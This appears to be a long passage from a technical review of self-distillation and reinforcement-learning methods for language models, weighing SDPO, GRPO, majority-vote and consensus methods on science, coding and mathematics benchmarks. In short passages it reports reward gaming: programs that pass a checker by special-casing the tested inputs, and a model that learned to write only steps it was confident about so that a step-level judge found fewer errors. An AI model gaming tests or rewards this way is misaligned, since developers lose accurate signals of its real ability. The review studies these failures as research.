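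Some of SDPO's early plateau may also come from its high learning rate, which makes each update larger, rather than from self-distillation. SDPO used a rate ten times that of GRPO, which Hübotter and colleagues had chosen for its results within five hours. They also ran GRPO at SDPO's higher rate, with one update per batch. On Qwen3-8B, this version gained at most 0.2 points on any science subject between the first and fifth hours. At the lower rate, GRPO was slower on chemistry at first, scoring 52.2% after one hour, but it reached 71.6% after five, compared with 63.4% at the higher rate.

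### Routing and mixing the two signals

Sample routing uses SDPO only where it seems to help. A failed rollout with a correct sibling gets token-by-token scores from the self-teacher, and every other rollout gets its GRPO advantage. In a group with three successes and five failures, GRPO trains on the successes and self-distillation on the failures. A group with no success goes to GRPO and provides no signal. In the chemistry run, about 40% of rollouts initially went to self-distillation, and the share fell as the model improved.

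The method also gives less weight to positions where the self-teacher is unsure. The weight is proportional to exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the self-teacher's prediction at that position. A position with an entropy of 2 therefore counts about a sixth as much as one with an entropy of 0.2.

After ten hours of training, sample routing had the best score on every task with both models. On Qwen3-8B, its average was 3.4 points above GRPO's. Without the entropy weights, its average was 1.6 points above GRPO's, so routing and the weights contributed about equally. Sample routing used half the learning rate of SDPO, which may explain some of the improvement in stability.

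Mixing the two advantages on every rollout worked less well. In the longer runs on Qwen3-8B, the mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO averaged 67.2% after one hour, slightly ahead of routing. It averaged 72.3% after both five and ten hours, below plain GRPO. A mixture still applies the self-teacher's scores to correct rollouts, so it doesn't remove the conflict between different correct solutions.

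*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) routes whole groups instead, using GRPO if any rollout in the group succeeds and self-distillation if they all fail. On the four science subjects, this raised average accuracy from 56.67% with GRPO to 70.31%. But the groups that use self-distillation have no correct sibling, so the privileged information must come from elsewhere. The result supports using self-distillation where GRPO has no signal, but it is not evidence for learning from siblings.

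### Why the method failed for search agents

A search agent alternates between reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results before it answers. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained such an agent from Qwen2.5-3B-Base. The agent could search a copy of Wikipedia, and it sampled five rollouts of up to four turns per question. The self-teacher saw a successful sibling, including the passages that sibling had retrieved, and scored only the text the agent had written.

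When the self-teacher shared the student's current weights, the success rate stayed near zero for much of training. The self-teacher often answered more questions correctly than the student, so a weak teacher doesn't explain the failure. The student had fallen into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that hardly depended on the question. As successes became rarer, fewer groups had a correct sibling to show the teacher, and the training signal shrank further.

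Yang and colleagues think the retrieved passages are part of the problem. In one of their examples, the question asks which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles. The self-teacher's prompt already contains three passages from the sibling's search, followed by the answer, while the student has to decide what to search for without those passages. A self-teacher that already has the evidence may favour steps that make sense only once the search is over.

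A slowly updated self-teacher stabilised training, and the agent's average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 11.4% before training to 20.6%. GRPO reached 34.8%. Adding self-distillation to GRPO made the results worse, even though the objective still included the checker's marks.

The near-zero runs are not a fair measure of the method, since Hübotter and colleagues had already found that a self-teacher without stabilisation fails. In their coding tests, the unstabilised self-teacher reached at most 36.1%, compared with 48.8% to 50.6% for three more stable versions. The 20.6% result is a better comparison, but the model was small, and the loss used only the token the agent had written at each position rather than the 100 most likely ones. Some of the gap to GRPO may come from these differences.

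Yang and colleagues also tried a separate, larger teacher with 7 billion parameters. Adding a successful sibling to its prompt lowered the training success rate. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks, where a 14-billion-parameter teacher trained Qwen3-4B. Showing the teacher successful and failed siblings raised the student's accuracy from 59.6% to 66.4% on tool use and from 60.9% to 61.9% on coding. Sibling demonstrations therefore don't always harm distillation, and retrieval may make them misleading for search agents.

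### Adding failures to the prompt

Yu and colleagues report some of the largest gains over SDPO when the model is its own teacher. With two successes and one failure in the self-teacher's prompt, Qwen3-8B reached 74.3% on chemistry, 76.3% on physics, 55.7% on biology and 78.6% on materials science. SDPO scored 5 to 11 points lower on each. The new method also beat SDPO on tool use (66.7% to 63.5%) and coding (61.8% to 49.5%).

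Much of the gain seems to come from the failed sibling. On chemistry, one success in the prompt gave 51.9%, and adding a second success raised this only to 52.6%. Adding a failure to the two successes raised it to 74.3%. A failure alone gave 35.7%, below the untrained model's 43.0%, which suggests the self-teacher needs a correct solution to use a wrong one.

The size of the chemistry gain is uncertain. Yu and colleagues report 62.9% for SDPO in their main comparison but 51.9% in their test with one successful sibling, which is nearly the same condition. Their GRPO scores on the science subjects are close to those Li, Yang and colleagues recorded after one hour, so the runs were probably short. These experiments don't test whether the method is more stable than SDPO in long training.

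### When almost every rollout fails

In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks on which a model rarely produces a correct sibling. In one task, Manufactoria, the model writes programs in an unfamiliar language to check whether a sequence of colours contains a given pattern. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded in 0.38% of attempts. At that rate, no more than about 3% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. The training setting allowed only one rollout per prompt, so SDPO had to rely on error messages, and it reached a success rate of 0.95%.

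Their alternative reached 35.80%. After each failure, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong and adds any general lesson to a list that it keeps throughout training. It also stores successful answers. The self-teacher sees the explanation, the list and a stored success if there is one. On Manufactoria, this version passed 77.0% of individual test cases. The figure fell to 51.4% without the explanations and to 60.2% without the stored successes. Storing successes could also help ordinary sibling methods, since a rare correct answer would remain available in later steps. But the explanations need an environment that returns more than a pass-or-fail mark.

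Plain error messages can sometimes be enough for a self-teacher to help the student. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine coding problems that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. The self-teacher's token scores helped the student make progress even though the self-teacher initially solved almost none of these problems.

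Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested a task on which the model succeeds more often, labeling financial terms in company filings. SDPO scored 40.9%, and a version that also trained on each correct rollout, using that rollout as its own demonstration, scored 50.3%. This is compatible with the finding that self-distillation harms correct rollouts, because a rollout that serves as its own demonstration has no second solution to conflict with it.

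Their method also had problems late in training, with accuracy declining after about 60 steps on a task of writing simulations of bouncing objects. They suggest using self-distillation to reach a higher success rate and then switching to GRPO.

### Why the studies disagree

The length of training and the choice of checkpoint explain part of the disagreement. A developer who tests the model often and keeps the best version can benefit from SDPO's fast early gains. Even in the ten-hour experiments, SDPO's best scores on Qwen3-8B were higher than GRPO's in chemistry (80.6% to 78.9%) and physics (74.0% to 73.6%). A developer who trains for a fixed time and keeps the final version could get a much worse model. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on a small test set also inflates both methods' scores.

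The type of task matters at least as much. SDPO's clearest pass-or-fail successes are on science questions with fairly short answers, and it does much worse on competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on difficult mathematics and tested it on the AIME, a US high-school contest. On the 2024 problems, the untrained model scored 16.9%, SDPO 7.3% and GRPO 17.1%. Their own method, which puts successes and failures in the prompt, scored 28.5%. On the 2025 problems, SDPO again scored below the untrained model, while GRPO and their method both scored between 25% and 26%.

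Long reasoning may be part of the reason. *STEPS* (2026) tested SDPO and sample routing on mathematics with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. Answers became much shorter and entropy rose within 150 to 200 steps, and validation accuracy collapsed. The tests covered several divergences and teacher update rates, so a single bad setting is unlikely to be the cause. Sample routing also failed. Its entropy weights reduced self-distillation's influence but did not remove it. The stability that Li, Yang and colleagues observed on science questions therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

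In mathematics, a self-teacher can also lower accuracy when it is given reference solutions instead of sibling rollouts. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell with this setup from 49.8% to 34.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 29.8% to 23.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. DAPO, which learns from the checker's marks, improved both models. A self-teacher that has the solution may discourage the exploration that a student without it needs.

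Wu and colleagues got better results by giving the self-teacher a smaller role. They trained a second network to predict the student's chance of success from an unfinished answer and the reference solution. They then updated the student by comparing this prediction with the checker's mark. The self-teacher could change only some of the positive updates, by at most 20% in either direction. On four mathematics benchmarks, the second network raised average accuracy by 2.2 points over the same training without reference solutions, and the self-teacher added another 0.5.

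Model size explains less than the coding results suggested. After ten hours on the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's best average was 3.0 points behind GRPO's on Qwen3-4B and 2.9 points behind on Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The largest model trained in these experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Zhang, Li and colleagues used it for one simulation task, on which it initially succeeded in 1% of attempts, so there were almost no correct siblings to learn from.

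## What a correct final answer does and does not guarantee

A rollout that passes the checker makes a good demonstration if the checker accepts only correct answers, correct answers come from sound reasoning, and sound reasoning in one rollout is a useful guide for scoring another. GRPO uses only the sibling's reward, but a self-teacher with the sibling's full text in its prompt depends on all three conditions.

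### What the checker accepts

If a checker rejects a right answer, the group loses a possible demonstration, but SDPO, unlike GRPO, does not directly penalise the rejected rollout. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the template labels that answer "Correct solution:" and the self-teacher uses it to score the other rollouts.

Hübotter and colleagues encountered the first kind when selecting hard coding problems for individual training. They dropped one problem because rounding differences made the environment reject programs with correct logic.

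Accepting wrong answers is a particular risk in coding because a checker can run only a limited number of tests. The main coding runs used half of the tests for training, so a program that passed those and failed the others would still have become a demonstration. A program can also pass by treating the tested inputs as special cases. The environment's message for a wrong answer lists the input, the program's output and the expected output, which is enough information to write such a program. The full set of tests would expose many of these programs, but only after they had served as demonstrations.

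A checker that rarely accepts wrong answers can still let through a large share of them when right answers are also rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. About 2% of the accepted rollouts are wrong on a problem the model solves half the time, but about 28% are wrong on a problem it solves 5% of the time. At the 0.38% success rate with which a small Qwen3 model started on Manufactoria, the checker would accept about five wrong programs for every right one. The 2% is only an assumption, but at any fixed error rate the demonstrations are least reliable on the hardest problems.

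### Lucky guesses among four options

Checking a letter against an answer key is much more reliable than testing a program. But a model is more likely to be right by luck when there are fewer possible answers. SDPO's science questions have four options, and the prompt instructs the model to answer with only A, B, C or D.

A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions gets each one wrong with probability 3/4. All eight rollouts in a group are wrong with probability (3/4)⁸, or about 10%, so about 90% of groups contain at least one sibling that is correct by chance. On a contest like the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, about 0.8% of groups would contain one.

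A more realistic model might find the right method in 30% of its attempts at a question and guess in the rest. If a guess has a 25% chance of being right, the model answers correctly in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 47.5% of its attempts. Lucky guesses make up 17.5 of those 47.5 points, or 37% of its correct answers.

The overall share of lucky answers can understate the problem. Suppose instead that the model always applies the right method on 30% of questions and always guesses on the others. Its accuracy is again 47.5%, with the same 37% of correct answers due to luck. But it fails only on questions where it guesses, so every sibling the self-teacher uses to correct a failure was correct by luck.

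With four options, random guessing produces on average three wrong answers for every lucky one. If all wrong answers come from guessing, the lucky share of correct answers at accuracy a is (1 − a)/(3a). For Qwen3-8B in chemistry, that share is 48% at its starting accuracy of 41.2% and 8% at the 80.9% it reached after SDPO training. If the model can rule out two wrong options before guessing, there is one lucky answer for every wrong one, and the share at 80.9% is 24%. These figures are calculated from simple assumptions and do not measure what the model did.

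Olmo3-7B-Instruct started at 22.8% in chemistry and 16.2% in biology, both below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores are no evidence that the model could answer the questions, but they don't prove that it was guessing. Some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. If a fifth of the chemistry answers were unreadable, for example, the model would have been right on 28.5% of the rest. A consistent preference for plausible wrong options would also lower the score.

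Many of Olmo's first chemistry demonstrations may well have been lucky guesses, yet the model reached 80.0% on held-out questions, a score that guessing cannot produce. Lucky siblings evidently did not prevent learning here, perhaps because their share fell as the model improved. Part of the early gain could also have come from learning the answer format, which a lucky sibling demonstrates as well as any other.

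A sibling rollout that is correct by luck gives the self-teacher the right answer without a method for reaching it. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested self-distillation on a task that requires arithmetic in base 9. When the privileged information was only the final result, both the self-teacher and the student wrote less than 4% of their intermediate calculations in base 9. Unlike in SDPO, the self-teacher wrote the training text in these runs, but the results show that a model given a correct answer may not work out the method.

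### A right answer by estimation

One of the examples that Hübotter and colleagues use to illustrate SDPO's concise reasoning shows how little a correct multiple-choice letter reveals. SDPO answers a chemistry question in 764 tokens, while GRPO uses 5,549. The question asks for a molecule's logD, a measure of how it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, at a given acidity. The options are 1.32, 1.85, 2.61 and 3.76.

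The SDPO-trained model's answer states that all of the molecule's functional groups are neutral at this acidity and that its oily and water-attracting parts are balanced. It concludes that logD typically falls between 2.0 and 3.0 and calls 2.61, the only option in that range, a "reasonable estimate". This option is correct, but the passage Hübotter and colleagues print never derives the range from the molecule's structure, and the same sentences would fit many other molecules.

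Chemists also estimate logD, and the printed answer is abridged, so the example doesn't prove that the model guessed. The GRPO-trained model's reasoning is no sounder. The calculation it repeats four times only converts 1.85 out of logarithmic form, and gets 69.3 instead of about 70.8. Still, the checker would give the short answer full marks whether the estimate was informed or a guess. If the model had produced that answer during training, it could have become the demonstration for a sibling that was trying to calculate the value.

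### Why lucky answers cost GRPO less

Rewarding final answers can favour sound reasoning even though the checker never examines it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assuming that groups are large enough to give stable averages and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

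Let α be the chance that a rollout with sound reasoning is right, β the chance that one with unsound reasoning is right, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages in GRPO are

- sound reasoning: α − mean = (1 − p)(α − β)
- unsound reasoning: β − mean = −p(α − β)

Whenever α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound rollouts and negative for guesses. For the model that finds the method in 30% of its attempts, p is 0.3, α is 1 and β is 0.25, so sound rollouts average +0.525 and guesses average −0.225. Each lucky guess gets the same +0.525 as a sound rollout, but guesses average below zero because there are three unlucky ones for every lucky one, and each unlucky guess gets −0.475.

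Sibling teaching loses much of this correction because only rollouts with right answers become demonstrations. Wrong guesses therefore never offset the lucky ones, and 37% of the demonstrations rest on a guess. Yu and colleagues restore some of the missing information by adding failed siblings to the prompt.

The theorem has limits for GRPO too. If no rollout uses sound reasoning, p is zero and unsound reasoning has an average advantage of zero, so GRPO does not discourage it on average. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias from the model's initial training can happen to produce right answers, in which case GRPO may reinforce it.

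### How often the reasoning is flawed

Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training on Qwen2.5-32B and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge several times whether the reasoning in each rollout was accurate and complete. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily from the first steps, as the theorem predicts, but it rose slowly. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy increased faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

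In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a correct rollout as flawed if any step in its reasoning was logically invalid, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. Before training, 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts from three models were flawed. During reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so their results need not conflict. Ding and colleagues also found that flaws were most common on problems the model rarely solved. As a model improves, it starts to solve harder problems, and its flawed answers to these could offset better reasoning on easier ones. For sibling teaching, the link between flaws and difficulty matters more than the average flaw rate, because a flawed success on a hard problem usually has no sound sibling to replace it.

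These figures depend on language models as judges. Ding and colleagues found that many judges flag trivial matters, such as a fraction left unsimplified, which would inflate the share of rollouts counted as flawed. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) addresses this by separating flaws that the answer depends on from those that it doesn't. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, independently rated 239 correct rollouts on AIME problems and agreed on 228 of them. This agreement suggests that the judgements are not arbitrary, though it does not prove that either model is right.

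Correct answers reached without sound reasoning also distort pass@k. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@8 of 90%. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning and found that the original model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every k up to 1,024, though the difference was less clear on easier benchmarks. A fall in pass@k after training can therefore mean that the model lost some lucky answers as well as some real solutions.

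### Filtering out flawed successes

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect flawed successes, which are correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, and used it to set rewards. A correct answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a flawed success 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group with one flawed success and seven failures, the mean reward is −0.875, so the flawed success has an advantage of +0.875 before any normalization. In a group with five sound successes, one flawed success and two failures, the mean is 0.375, so the flawed success has an advantage of −0.375. The policy therefore learns from flawed successes at first and moves away from them once sound successes outnumber failures.

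This lowered the flawed share and raised accuracy on the AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while adding less than 20% to the training time. An earlier trial that treated flawed right answers as failures also raised accuracy in the end, but progress was slower at first. Flawed right answers evidently have some value early in training, which may also help explain Olmo's progress in chemistry.

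A sibling method could follow the same rule by choosing a demonstration that passes the detector and using a flawed one only if the group has no other. This would add a second outside judge, because the detector was trained on labels from the larger Qwen3-32B. If the student judged the demonstrations instead, the method would become more self-referential.

Judging the steps also creates new ways to game the reward. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, so its solutions had fewer detectable errors but larger gaps.

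### Why a flawed sibling may do more harm as text

Suppose a model samples a group of eight rollouts for the logD question and only one is correct, by luck. One of the failed siblings estimates the contribution of each part of the molecule, but makes an arithmetic slip at the end and picks the wrong option. GRPO penalizes every token in this rollout equally, and only slightly. If the approach usually works, its successes in other groups will offset the penalty.

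Because the self-teacher has the lucky answer in its prompt, it may assign a lower probability to a calculation than to a general remark about balance, and so give negative scores to the steps that were better than the sibling's. The lucky answer also determines the scores of the other six failures. At SDPO's average answer length on Qwen3-8B, about 181,000 advantages depend on this one flawed answer. In GRPO, the same answer affects the seven failures only by raising the group mean by 1/8.

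If a sibling's reasoning is implausible, the self-teacher may give it little weight, because it still has everything the model learned earlier. The self-teacher also only scores text that the student has already written. GRPO directly raises the probability of every token in a rollout that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, whereas an implementation of SDPO that skips correct rollouts does not. Experiments are needed to determine which method is harmed more by such rollouts.

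### Corrupting the demonstrations on purpose

The most direct test of the reply is in *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares self-distillation methods. The researchers trained with each method for one pass over 2,000 examples from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The self-teacher's demonstrations came from the dataset and gave the right answer with an explanation. In 5% to 20% of the examples, the researchers replaced the demonstration's answer with a wrong option. They also changed the answers in the other solved examples that some methods use. They left the student's prompts and the test questions unchanged.

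Two of the methods try to detect unreliable scores by having the self-teacher score the same student text with different solved examples in its prompt. They then give less weight to tokens whose scores vary between prompts. The method Jin and colleagues call token-level agreement does only this, while UniSD* adds further safeguards, including a slowly updated self-teacher.

| | Where the wrong answers enter | Accuracy with clean data | Largest reported loss |
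|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level agreement | Self-teacher's prompt | 82.4% | at most 0.8 points |
| UniSD* | Self-teacher's prompt | 82.7% | at most 0.8 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Text the student imitates | 81.1% | 5.2 points |

Jin and colleagues also describe SDFT, which is self-distillation without these weights, as stable, although it scored below the two weighted methods at every corruption rate. Its accuracy with clean data was 81.6%. In a fifth method, GKD, the wrong answers entered through the training targets, as they did in ordinary fine-tuning. GKD scored 81.7% with clean data.

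This supports the claim that a self-teacher can withstand some bad hints. But the loss of 0.8 points from corruption could have cancelled most of the gain from training. The untrained model scored 81.5% in the main experiments, so clean training added only 0.9 points with token-level agreement and 1.2 with UniSD*. Because the method changes the model so little, it also has little opportunity to harm it.

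The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also less direct than it looks in the table. Fine-tuning trains the student to write the wrong answer, whereas the self-teacher only has that answer in its prompt. Jin and colleagues note this difference and treat fine-tuning as a reference for another kind of corruption.

More importantly, the experiment tested the opposite of a lucky sibling. It changed the answer and, as described, left the explanation alone, so the self-teacher could detect the mismatch. A lucky sibling has a right answer with unsound reasoning written to support it, which is harder to detect. The untrained model also answered most of the questions correctly, unlike Olmo in chemistry. The corruption rate of 5% to 20% was lower than the share of flawed successes that Ding and colleagues found in most cases.

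*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to the lucky case by keeping the right answer and varying the reasoning. It trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a preference-based objective, using three forms of privileged information.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reasoning and answer | 77.3 | 69.0 | 45.6 |
| Answer only | 76.8 | 68.6 | 45.3 |
| Noisy reasoning and right answer | 76.9 | 68.8 | 45.2 |

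Noisy reasoning lowered the score by at most 0.4 points. But a stronger model wrote that reasoning, and much of it may have been sound, though the paper does not guarantee that it is correct. Removing the reasoning lowered the score by at most 0.5 points, so this method seems to make little use of it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a method in which the sibling's reasoning is supposed to show where a failed rollout went wrong.

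### Sound solutions can also be poor guides

The last assumption can fail even when both the answer and the reasoning are right. Robert and Qader describe experiments in which correct privileged information caused a relative drop in accuracy of up to 17% in models that reason at length. They attribute the drop to the self-teacher no longer hesitating once it has the answer.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) observed a smaller decline under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using full reference solutions as privileged information. When both the student and the self-teacher used thinking mode, average accuracy on four sets of contest problems fell from 53.5% to 50.7%.

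Li, Xue and colleagues turned thinking mode off for the student and on for the self-teacher, the combination that worked best for Zhao and colleagues. Accuracy rose to 56.2% when the self-teacher was given a solution and to 55.4% when it wasn't, so most of the improvement came from the difference between the two modes. The solution added 0.8 points on average, mainly on the 4-billion-parameter model, where it added 2.1. These experiments used dataset solutions and a fixed self-teacher, so the numbers don't directly apply to sibling rollouts. But they show that an improvement from self-distillation is not by itself evidence that the solution in the prompt was useful.

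*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) points out that when an agent acts in several steps, a complete successful demonstration contains later actions that were not available when the student made its decision, a problem Yang and colleagues suspected in their search agent. The paper instead uses a separate step to review the finished attempt and write a short diagnosis for each decision. The self-teacher then receives only the diagnosis for the decision it is scoring. This removes the later actions from its prompt, but the diagnosis must also be correct.

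## Picking the sibling by majority vote when nothing can check it

With a checker, one correct rollout in a group is enough to supply the teacher signal. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, show the self-teacher the shortest correct rollout, have it score the opening of the longest wrong one, and add the resulting loss to GRPO's. On three mathematics contests, Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 points higher with this method than with GRPO alone.

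Without a checker, a majority vote can select a wrong rollout even when the group contains a correct one. Suppose the right answer is 2, and of eight rollouts, one ends in 2, five end in 8, and two end in other numbers. The majority answer is 8, so a rollout ending in 8 goes into the self-teacher's prompt, and training pulls the only correct rollout toward it. Majority vote works only on problems where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

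### What a majority can establish

Take a question with two possible answers and nine independent samples. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability

Σₖ C(9, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

which is about 73%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 27% of the time. With 101 samples, the two figures become about 98% and 2%. More samples identify the model's most common answer more surely, whether or not it is true. The draws are independent, but they all come from one model, so a misconception is already part of the 0.4 and does not average out.

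*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The model's most common answer can be wrong, or a small sample can miss the most common answer. Taking more samples reduces only the second.

Majority voting tolerates more wrong samples when a problem has many possible answers. If 30% of the samples give the right answer, it usually wins when the other 70% scatter over many different numbers, but loses if 40% make the same mistake. On a four-option question, the wrong 70% are split among only three letters, so a wrong option can easily get more votes than the right one.

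### The vote as a reward

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker in GRPO with a majority vote. Their method samples 64 rollouts per question and gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that matches the consensus answer and 0 to the rest. GRPO then trains on 32 of them. They trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%.

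The AIME result is surprising because the consensus answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start. But 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong rollout correctly gets 0 whenever its answer differs from the consensus answer, even if the consensus answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

Even when 92% of rewards are correct, GRPO can still reinforce a wrong answer. If 11 of 64 rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other 53 give scattered wrong answers, 83% of the rewards are correct because those 53 rollouts are rightly marked wrong. But the 11 incorrect rewards are the only positive ones, so GRPO makes the popular wrong answer more likely. Rewards that are correct despite a wrong vote don't help a self-teacher, because its prompt contains a single voted rollout, whose answer is either right or wrong.

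### CANON, which trains on the whole group

CANON, a method from Gkountouras and colleagues, samples 32 rollouts per question and finds the consensus answer. Among the rollouts that reach this answer, it picks the one with the highest average token log-probability under the model. The prompt for the self-teacher, a frozen copy of the initial model, presents this rollout as "a correct solution", however small the majority. The self-teacher then scores all 32 rollouts, including those that already agree with the vote, and the student learns from these scores by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training makes one pass over the data, which takes about 13 updates and 1.2 GPU-hours for the 83 questions in the AMC set, from another US high-school contest.

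In the main experiments, models again trained on the test questions without their answers. CANON raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 66.0% to 76.5% on AMC. TTRL reached 70.3% and took 8.1 GPU-hours. GRPO with an answer key reached 79.6% after 19.2 GPU-hours, but its lead over CANON was not statistically significant.

To measure how much voting hurts the method, Gkountouras and colleagues replaced the voted rollout with one whose answer matched the answer key, sampling a question up to 512 times to find one. They kept the voted rollout for the few questions where they found none. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is an unusually direct comparison between picking the sibling with an outside checker and picking it by the model's own votes.

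| | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: one sample right | 66.0 | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Before training: majority of 32 right | 83.1 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Before training: at least one of 32 right | 85.5 | 56.7 | 74.2 |
| After training with the voted rollout | 76.5 | 44.6 | 54.6 |
| After training with the confirmed rollout | 76.9 | 48.0 | 62.5 |

The second and third rows help explain the larger gap on GPQA. A checker improves on a majority vote only when the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. In the 32 samples taken before training, this happened on about 2 of the 83 AMC questions, none of the 30 AIME questions and about 24 of the 198 GPQA questions. With only 30 questions, the 3.4-point gap on AIME could be due to chance.

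The GPQA gap may also overstate the value of a checker, because training with the answer key used information about the test questions. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained both versions on AMC and tested them on GPQA, which was new to them, the version trained with voted rollouts scored 48.9% and the version trained with confirmed ones scored 49.9%.

Those tests also show that the improvement carries over to new questions. Training on AMC raised the AIME 2024 score from 32.5% to 39.5%. The same training raised the score only from 36.1% to 37.1% on 29 problems from the 2026 AIME, which appeared after the model's training data ended. This is the cleanest of the four tests and shows little gain in single-sample accuracy, though the set is too small to rule out a larger benefit.

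### U-OPSD, which trains only on disagreement

Li and colleagues train only on the rollouts that disagree with the vote. Their method, U-OPSD, samples eight rollouts per problem and uses the problem if at least four give the same answer. The longest rollout with that answer goes into the prompt of a frozen self-teacher, which scores the rollouts with other answers. If all eight agree, the problem provides no training signal. A rollout that hits the length limit before giving an answer lowers the vote share but is otherwise ignored.

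The training data were the statements of about 30,000 mathematics problems, and the tests were five separate benchmarks, so no test questions were used in training. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Reference solution" is the method of Zhao and colleagues, rerun by Li and colleagues.

| | Untrained | GRPO with answer key | Reference solution | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
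| Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 74.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 76.1 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

For these scores, Li and colleagues saved the model every 25 steps for 150 steps and reported the best checkpoint's result. Choosing that checkpoint requires the test answers, which a developer without labels would not have. Gkountouras and colleagues avoid this by training for a fixed single pass, and they note that in one of their runs TTRL's best checkpoint beat its last by 2 points. Both self-distillation methods in the table had the same choice of checkpoints, so picking the best one probably affects their gains over the untrained model more than the difference between them.

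It is still surprising that a vote beats a worked solution, but part of the reason may be which problems each method trains on. U-OPSD automatically skips problems on which all the rollouts agree. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar selection with the reference-solution method, using U-OPSD's 4,096-token limit on rollouts. On Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 50.4% when trained on all the problems and 53.3% when trained only on those where at most six of eight rollouts agreed. On Qwen3-4B, the selection made no difference. Chen and colleagues also wrote their own version of U-OPSD, which reached 56.9% on Qwen3-8B and 48.5% on Qwen3-4B, so the original gains do not depend on one team's code.

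U-OPSD's results depend on the choice of divergence. It uses forward KL. When this was replaced with the Jensen–Shannon divergence that CANON uses, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.3%, no better than without training. CANON worked with either divergence, scoring 78.2% on AMC with forward KL.

### Penalising the minority

*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue et al., 2026) uses dissenting rollouts as examples of what to avoid. Its method, CoDA, samples ten rollouts and requires only two to agree. A frozen self-teacher is given one rollout that reached the consensus answer, and it scores a student rollout that was not part of the vote. This consensus half of the method resembles U-OPSD.

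The other half takes a dissenting rollout and penalises the student for giving its tokens a high probability. For each token v, let S(v) be the student's current probability and S₀(v) the initial model's, both without privileged information. The penalty is

log(1 + exp(β · ℓ)) − log 2, where ℓ = log[S(v)/S₀(v)].

It is positive if the token's probability has risen, negative if it has fallen, and zero if it has not changed. Guo and colleagues describe it as a mild constraint that keeps minority answers from becoming more likely than they were at the start.

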